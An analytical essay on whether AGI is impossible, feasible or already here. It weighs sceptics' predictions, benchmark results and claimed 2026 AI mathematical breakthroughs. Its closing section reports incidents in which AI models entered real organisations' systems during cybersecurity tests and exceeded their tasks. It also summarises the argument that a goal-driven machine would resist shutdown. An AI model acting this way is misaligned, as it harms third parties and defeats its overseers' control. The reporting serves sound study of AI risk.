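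Marcus's main objection is that neural networks perform poorly under distribution shift, a problem he has written about since 1998. His *Review of past predictions* (2025) says that the weaknesses he pointed out long ago, such as errors of fact and reasoning, persist, but that AI will "presumably solve all of these someday". He puts his hopes in world models and in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He has argued that models which write and run computer code are already such hybrids. If so, the leading companies have been moving toward the approach he favors for some time, and it is hard to tell which methods he still thinks are wrong.

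LeCun has also given a mathematical reason to distrust long answers. An LLM produces one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

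The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit present models well. A model that reasons before answering can notice a mistake and go back, and a model that writes code can test it by running it. AI systems have produced long proofs that proof-checking software accepts, which would be nearly impossible if errors could only accumulate.

### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. The AAAI report included a survey of the association's community with 475 respondents. According to AAAI, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About 20% of respondents were students, two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

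The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which themes to answer questions about. For example, slightly over 55% chose reasoning and only 31% chose robotics. According to the report, this self-selection can bias the results. People who work on methods other than LLMs may also have their own reasons to think those methods are needed. In the reasoning part of the survey, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

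Press coverage made the finding sound broader than it was. Gizmodo attributed the view that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way to "a panel of hundreds", confusing the 24 panel members with the survey's respondents. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* stayed closer to the question but applied the percentage to all 475 respondents. The Decoder's headline was about language models, although the question covered every current approach. Neither these headlines nor the report says that AGI is impossible, and the report's robotics chapter says there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines with human-level abilities or better.

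The question was also about *scaling up* the approaches of the time, and developers have since done much more than that. They have put far more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, and have given models tools and ways to keep notes. If a descendant of ChatGPT became an AGI, a respondent who answered "very unlikely" in 2025 could still have been right about scaling.

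### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from a group at Apple, reported an experiment that many sceptics took as confirmation of their view. The group used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time by increasing the size without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

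Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Telling a model the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Marcus asked in a headline whether the findings were a knockout blow for LLMs.

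Within days there was a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author thanks the AI model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". It makes some good points anyway. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes

$$2^N - 1$$

moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. At about ten tokens a move, the second solution would be over 300,000 tokens long, several times the models' limit. Some of the larger river puzzles had no solution at all, and the automatic scoring counted the models as having failed them. When the reply asked models for a program that would print the solution to the fifteen-disk puzzle, they could write one.

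The limit on output doesn't fully explain the failures, because models were already failing at around ten disks, where a full solution would have fitted easily. LeCun's formula suggests a more ordinary explanation than an inability to reason, since a model that gets 99% of moves right has almost no chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row. People would also make mistakes if they had to write out a thousand moves, and most would want to use a computer. The experiment did find a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure exactly without tools, but it didn't show that they were unable to understand the procedure.

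### Easy questions, sixteen times

Later models do much better at following rules, at least on short tasks. The evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that a team at Google published in November. It contains 544 questions that look easy but that at least one model had got wrong. Typical tasks are counting the mugs without steam in a picture or reordering the letters of a string. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

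The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries. The average of the top five fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic families, which include manipulating symbols strictly by rule. However, all of these tasks are far shorter than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

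Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right would pass only 70% of families. Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, and it was very steady on the rest. These blind spots are also narrow, since in most of the families that a leading model failed, it missed only one of the four questions.

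People also made mistakes. Four people answered each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of them got right. Even then, individual answers were right 90.8% of the time. Nobody had to answer sixteen times in a row, but a person with that success rate, whose mistakes were independent, would answer correctly all sixteen times in about one question family in five. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that AI models sometimes fail at simple things, but much weaker evidence that they are less reliable than people.

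The kinds of error are better evidence about the wrong-method claim than the totals are. About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while the reverse was true of the models. More reasoning didn't help much with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

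This fits LeCun's view that machines that learned mainly from text would see poorly. Marcus can point to another 8% of wrong answers, in which a model solved the familiar version of a riddle and missed a changed detail. But the errors are disappearing quickly. GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9% of the visual families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, passed 90.2%, so if present methods have a ceiling in vision, it must be above that.

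Tasks that call for judgement may be harder for AI models than questions with a definite answer. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether the model succeeded, as it can in mathematics and coding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has added tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models had to design new AI evaluations, among other things. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

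There is a similar gap in programming. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. These results seem to me to support the wrong-method claim better than any of the puzzles do, since most valuable work includes parts that nobody can check automatically.

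### Pretraining slows down, then speeds up

In 2025 sceptics made a more direct argument, that progress from the method seemed to be slowing. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that help to test this claim.

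They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers measure it. They give the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\ln p_1 + \dots + \ln p_n}{n}.$$

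overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses on samples of OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A lower loss means better predictions, and these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate.

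Marcus was half right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's pretraining had more or less stalled. But its models kept improving, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Pretraining then began to improve again.

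Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure why. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and got the benefit of two years of research all at once. If that is right, the steep part of the curve won't last. Mowshowitz raises the worry that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

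The loss measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, not whether it can learn on the job or understand a room full of furniture. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. The figures refute the claim that pretraining had reached its limit in 2025, but they don't address LeCun's objections about memory and the physical world.

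### The sceptics' dated predictions

Marcus has published more checkable predictions than most people in this debate, and LeCun has made some memorable ones.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it | Failed; chatbots could soon answer such questions |
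| Marcus, 2022 | Pure scaling of LLMs would run into diminishing returns | Held for OpenAI's pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but not in 2026 |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Held |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Made-up facts and reasoning errors would persist through the year | Held |
| Marcus, January 2025 (medium confidence) | Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025 | Failed |
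| LeCun, January 2025 | Within three to five years, nobody sensible would rely on LLMs of the present kind | Not yet due |
| Marcus, December 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Disputed, and depends on the definition |
| Marcus, December 2025 | People would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble | Looks wrong; Anthropic had a very successful stock market launch in 2026 |

By his own count, Marcus got sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 right, including one that no system would solve more than four of the tasks he had set with Brundage. That is a good record, but many of the predictions were that things would stay as they were: copyright lawsuits would continue, AI would use a lot of electricity, and humanoid robots would attract hype. He has admitted he was "flat out wrong about investors".

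Sceptics have been most accurate when predicting that AGI would not arrive by a particular deadline, and least accurate when claiming that a machine would never learn some specific thing. Enthusiasts have missed deadlines too, including Elon Musk, who guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. But people who follow the field closely have also been too cautious. In mid-January 2026, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete that year, and by early March the prediction already looked too conservative.

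## The case that AGI is feasible, and that it has arrived

People who bet on when AGI will arrive mostly take for granted that somebody could build one. Their usual reason is that nature has already produced general intelligence, in the human brain. Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce general intelligence.
2. Evolution arrived at them without foresight, by keeping small changes that helped animals survive and reproduce.
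3. Nothing that anyone knows about physics or biology reserves the result for living tissue.
4. So people, who can plan ahead and choose their materials, could in principle build a machine with general intelligence.

LeCun would object to the word "general" in the first premise, but the argument works just as well with "whatever people have" instead. Someone who thinks the mind depends on an immaterial soul will reject the premise altogether, but Landgrebe and Smith can't, since they are materialists. They answer a version of the argument that relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the version above doesn't use. If Penrose were right that the brain uses a process no computer can imitate, engineers could try to build a machine that used the same process. The argument would then support only the claim that some kind of machine could work, not necessarily one made of ordinary computer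 chips.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because "nothing that anyone knows" allows for something nobody has discovered. Still, computers now have some of the abilities that once seemed most likely to be unique to living things, such as talking about almost any subject.

The second premise gives less support than people often think to the claim that general intelligence can't be very hard to find. An unguided process did find it, but any creature able to ask the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on a trillion others. Crows and octopuses give some independent evidence. Their ancestors split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, and they can also solve unfamiliar problems, so at least part of the route to general intelligence was probably not a freak accident.

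The argument leaves the method, the cost and the date open. An AGI might need a body, something like a childhood, or hardware that nobody has designed yet. A brain runs on about 20 watts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the electricity for 90 minutes of a person's thinking at about 0.6 cents, and the cost of Astra's best score on the benchmark at nearly $19,000. The brain is evidence that general intelligence can be cheap, but it doesn't establish how cheaply engineers can produce it. The argument was just as good in 1950 as it is now, so it can't be used to predict when an AGI will arrive.

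It also gives no reason to expect machines to stop at human-level intelligence. As Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point."

### From the first chatbots to the *Nature* commentary

The claim that AGI has arrived needs evidence about a particular system. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offered some in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could repeat instructions and choose between them depending on a condition, so it had a wider range of uses than earlier calculating machines. Later computers were better in almost every way, but they weren't more general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig likewise expected much better AI models to follow,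 but thought those of 2023 were already general.

The comparison usefully separates generality from skill, but ENIAC's generality has an exact meaning: a machine with its features can run any program if it has enough memory and time. Nobody has a comparable result for language models. A user can ask a chatbot to do anything, but that doesn't mean the chatbot can do it.

Agüera y Arcas now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since some who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, that is a discovery about LLMs, which researchers have to establish by testing what the models can do.

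In February 2026 four professors at the University of California, San Diego, made a more detailed case in *Nature*. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work in fields ranging from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning. Johnson, who described the commentary for their university, reports that they define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning doing well in those domains. The definition doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of thinking or superintelligence.

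They then look for evidence at three levels:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another group at the university had found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert level requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
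- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve.

They conclude that leading models have reached the Turing-test and expert levels, and that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

Chen and colleagues answer many objections by comparing models with people. They liken models' tendency to make things up to people's false memories. They also argue that lacking a body doesn't rule out intelligence, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

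Each of these answers is fair, because a machine shouldn't have to meet a standard that people fail. But although there is probably a person who lacks any one thing that a model lacks, this doesn't show that a system lacking all of them is generally intelligent. Hawking could hardly move in later life, but he had grown up moving around, and he kept learning from experience. The expert level has a similar problem. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly plan a journey and follow a film, so the medal is evidence of much more than mathematics. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel warned, good test results may not be evidence of such wider abilities in a machine.

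In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that people who announce its arrival have weakened it to success on benchmarks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of the older standard. They also argue that behaviour alone can't show intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. This argument doesn't fit well with their use of Legg and Hutter, whose formula adds up how well an agent performs, regardless of how it does so.

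The factual objections from Quattrociocchi and colleagues are stronger. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. This difference shows up in behaviour, so a definition based on performance can take account of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set and correct their work.

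Quattrociocchi and colleagues were less impressed that models had solved some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They replied that some of those problems had stayed unsolved because they were obscure, not because they were deep. This was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't apply to the problems AI has solved since.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said twice that AGI has arrived. He first said so to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026. Fortune (2026) notes that Fridman had given him an unusual but testable standard: whether an AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" but gave no standard. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more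 GPUs are coming* (2026), he also promised more Nvidia chips in the same post.

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

Brockman was more careful, stating "I think we're there" as a personal belief. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. Brockman also pointed out that the term no longer had any contractual effect.

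In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman said "I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what other people would accept as AGI. He has never said that Astra meets a particular definition, so showing that it fails one would not refute him.

### The AGI Society's assessment

On 10 September the AGI Society, a group of researchers that publishes a journal on the subject, assessed both men's claims. The AGI Society noted that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. They ask for very different things:

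- Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person.
- The Lovelace Test requires it to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.
- The Wozniak Coffee Test sends it into a stranger's kitchen to make coffee.
- The Nilsson Employment Test asks whether it could do the jobs that people do for a living.
- The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test puts it in a series of computer-generated environments and adapts to how fast and how capable it is.

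The only evidence the Society could cite for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test came from earlier GPT models. The coffee test would require connecting Astra to a robot, and a failure might then result from the robot rather than from Astra.

The Society also lists benchmark scores, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that Astra answered with the help of tools. These percentages don't measure how close Astra is to AGI. Hardly anyone could match its score on Humanity's Last Exam, but a system could score that high and still be unable to do things almost anyone can, such as make coffee.

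The assessment states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that this problem is older than today's models. People could still judge a claim that AGI has arrived if a system passed every test on the list, because few would then care which test was correct. Astra does extremely well on some, has middling results on others and hasn't taken the rest, so whether it counts as AGI depends on which tests one chooses.

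### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, comes closest to measuring what AGI researchers originally cared about. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's previous best model scored 7.8%, according to Forlini.

The software that connects a model to a game is called a harness. It sends the model a series of requests, and ARC Prize tested Astra with two versions. With the standard harness, Astra's private reasoning doesn't carry over from one request to the next, and it keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The other harness preserves the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize also varied how much effort Astra put into reasoning:

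| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra solved nearly everything with hardly any extra effort, so the lower scores don't mean the games were too hard for it. Without that memory, it had to work things out again or rely on notes that might leave out something important. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved. Oddly, Astra did worse on the standard harness with low effort than with none. Perhaps a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, where it survives.

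ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the standard harness, which also allows fair comparisons between models from different companies. But human players aren't limited to a notebook for memory, so the higher score seems the better comparison with them.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used about half as many actions on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

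Counting actions measures how much experience of a game the player needs, but not the computing between moves or what the model learned in training. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize therefore claims only that the result is "meaningful progress towards generalization".

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The tasks that Marcus uses as a standard come from a bet. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten, leaving out anything that involves physical action:

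| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do the same with a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language |
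| The very best people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides who wins. The bet allows roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

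Even a system that did everything in the first two rows would need two of the four hardest tasks to reach eight. Almost no human could do that. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is fair if they are treated as requirements. But under the bet's terms, eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not a condition for it. A system that managed six might still be an AGI, just as a person who managed four would still be generally intelligent.

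Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it could pass the video game task. Recent work in mathematics suggests that AI can also do some of the tasks in the bottom row. If the judges accepted both the discoveries and the computer-checkable proofs, AI could reach eight tasks by also doing all those for ordinary adults and experts. The outcome would then depend on how reliably it can write legal briefs and obituaries.

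### Results in mathematics and computer science

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. According to the AGI Society, an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check, and verified it.

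On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) includes the proof and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, completed the day after the proof was found. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

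An unreleased Anthropic model made the main discovery in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the standard methods take about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and many results about other problems depended on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted this with a method that takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. They also refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that the model produced the proof and that the two of them simplified and strengthened it. For a million numbers, the ratio of the old number of steps to the new one is roughly

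$$\frac{n^{2}}{n^{1.9992}} = n^{0.0008} \approx 1.011,$$

so the saving is about 1%, even before allowing for any extra work that the new method requires. The discovery matters because researchers had built so much on the assumption that it was impossible.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

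Obscurity cannot explain why these problems had stayed open. Their solutions also make it hard to argue that AI falls short of the highest level in the *Nature* commentary, at least in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check a hiring decision, so a machine could be the world's best mathematician and still be poor at choosing between two job applicants.

It also matters which system did the work. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits it with helping to solve other long-standing problems. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model, and the AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. Still, the claim that AGI has arrived only requires that *some* existing system is an AGI. A company's unreleased model might qualify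 even if Astra doesn't, though outsiders would have trouble testing it.

### Which objections are about the facts

Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do. His objection is almost entirely about the definition of AGI. Nobody disputes how much text the models train on, but Bach counts it against their intelligence, while OpenAI's and DeepMind's definitions don't include it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which sounds closer to Bach's view. But its test measures only what a system needs to learn a new game, so Astra can beat people on it and still fail Bach's standard.

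Goertzel disputes both. How far an AGI must go beyond its training data depends on how AGI is defined, but whether Astra does only what he could do himself is a question of fact. The mathematical results show that AI can now do things no person had managed. They don't quite disprove his claim, because he was describing his own use of Astra and most of the results came from other models. His remark that Astra lacks a creative spark is harder to assess, and if solving a famous problem isn't enough to show one, he would need to describe something that is.

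Another disagreement is about whether an AGI has to learn continuously. Brockman's interviewer suggested that it might, rather than writing notes to itself. Brockman answered that whether memories end up in the model's parameters or in a notebook is a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. He seems right about the definition, but notes have to work as well as learning does. Astra's scores on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 show how much worse a model can do when it has only its own notes to rely on.

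Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, since a later version of Astra still got some of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong. Such failures count against the claim that AGI has arrived only if an AGI has to match every human ability, as Walsh assumes. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, told the magazine that Astra hasn't achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a good reason to withhold judgement, but not to say that Astra falls short.

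Marcus's doubts are mostly about the facts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance and is delighted that it builds the kind of symbolic models he has long favoured. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down objects, rules and plans in a compact code of its own. When it could also run programs, it wrote tools for particular games, including one that solved mazes and one that predicted where guards would move.

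Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and to do best where a computer can check the answer. The evidence so far mostly supports him. Astra scores far higher in mathematics than on AutomationBench, and METR's tests of judgement also support his view. He and Brockman could settle this part of the dispute without agreeing on what AGI means, by giving Astra ordinary work that nobody had prepared it for and seeing how often it fails.

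## Whether AI is safe if AGI is impossible

If nobody can build an AGI, people may seem to have little to fear from AI. Landgrebe and Smith think so, and a summary of their book, University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), calls the widespread fear that AI will transform society "founded on an error". On this view, a machine more powerful than people is impossible, and so is a machine that could "will" a takeover. Written out, the argument is short:

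1. AI could be seriously dangerous only if it were an AGI.
2. AGI is impossible.
3. So AI can't be seriously dangerous.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise needs as much support as the second. Landgrebe and Smith may not accept the first premise in this general form, since they blame outages on AI-written code. They are mostly answering people who fear a takeover, though "without fear" is a broader claim.

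*Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, collects several similar arguments. A report from AI100, a long-term study of AI, stated that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible", but Russell found no argument for this in the report. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued instead that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions.

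Russell answers Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees would still survive only because people let them.

### How much generality each danger needs

"Serious danger" covers several things, and they require very different abilities.

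| Danger | What the AI would have to do | Does it take an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One harmful thing well, for a person who handles the rest | No |
| Cyberattack | Find and exploit weaknesses in software | No |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | Take many steps alone, with access to real systems | No |
| Job loss | The main tasks of an occupation, at a competitive price | Not for one occupation, but probably for most of them at once |
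| Concentration of power | Work for which a ruler or a company now needs many willing people | Depends on how many people it replaces |
| Takeover | Plan, hack, persuade and control physical resources while people try to stop it | Probably something close to one |

In Edge's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who thinks that talk of AI taking over is mythology, gives a good example of misuse. He imagines that someone invents a cheap assassination drone that anyone can print at home, and that either teenagers or terrorists send out the drones or an AI does. The victims die in both cases, so he concludes that society should worry about the drones and forget about the AI. But an AI that helped people design such drones would let more people make them, even if it could do little else.

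Concentrating power doesn't require AGI either. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. A system that could read everyone's messages and pick out the disloyal would replace many of those people, even if it could do nothing else. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is much more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others than of AI wiping out humanity.

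The first premise is most plausible when the danger is an AI takeover. But a takeover might require much less than what Landgrebe and Smith say is impossible. They maintain that nobody can engineer a machine that rivals the cognitive performance of a crow. Even if they are right, a program that can break into a bank's computer systems is still dangerous. To rule out a takeover, they would have to show that machines can't acquire the particular abilities it requires, and machines are already good at some of these, such as finding flaws in software.

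They also argue that, whatever machines are able to do, there can be no "machine will", because every AI application rests on human intentions. Russell answers that a machine doesn't need a will to resist being switched off. If it is pursuing a goal that someone gave it, being switched off would make it fail, so staying on is a step towards the goal. A machine that starts from human intentions can therefore do things that nobody intended.

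### Models that entered real systems

This happened several times in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, and the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth in records that search had missed, then searched a broader set of about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

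In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

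The earliest of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026. Hassabis said that month that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He may well have been right, but that did not protect the organisations whose systems the model entered.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames the companies' "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have kept the agents away from real systems.

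That is part of the explanation for Anthropic's four cases, but it doesn't fit the British one, where the testers had deliberately turned on internet access and the model then did things outside the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security too, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". A company has some interest in blaming a mysterious model rather than its own engineers, so it matters that Anthropic admits to poor security as well as faults in the models.

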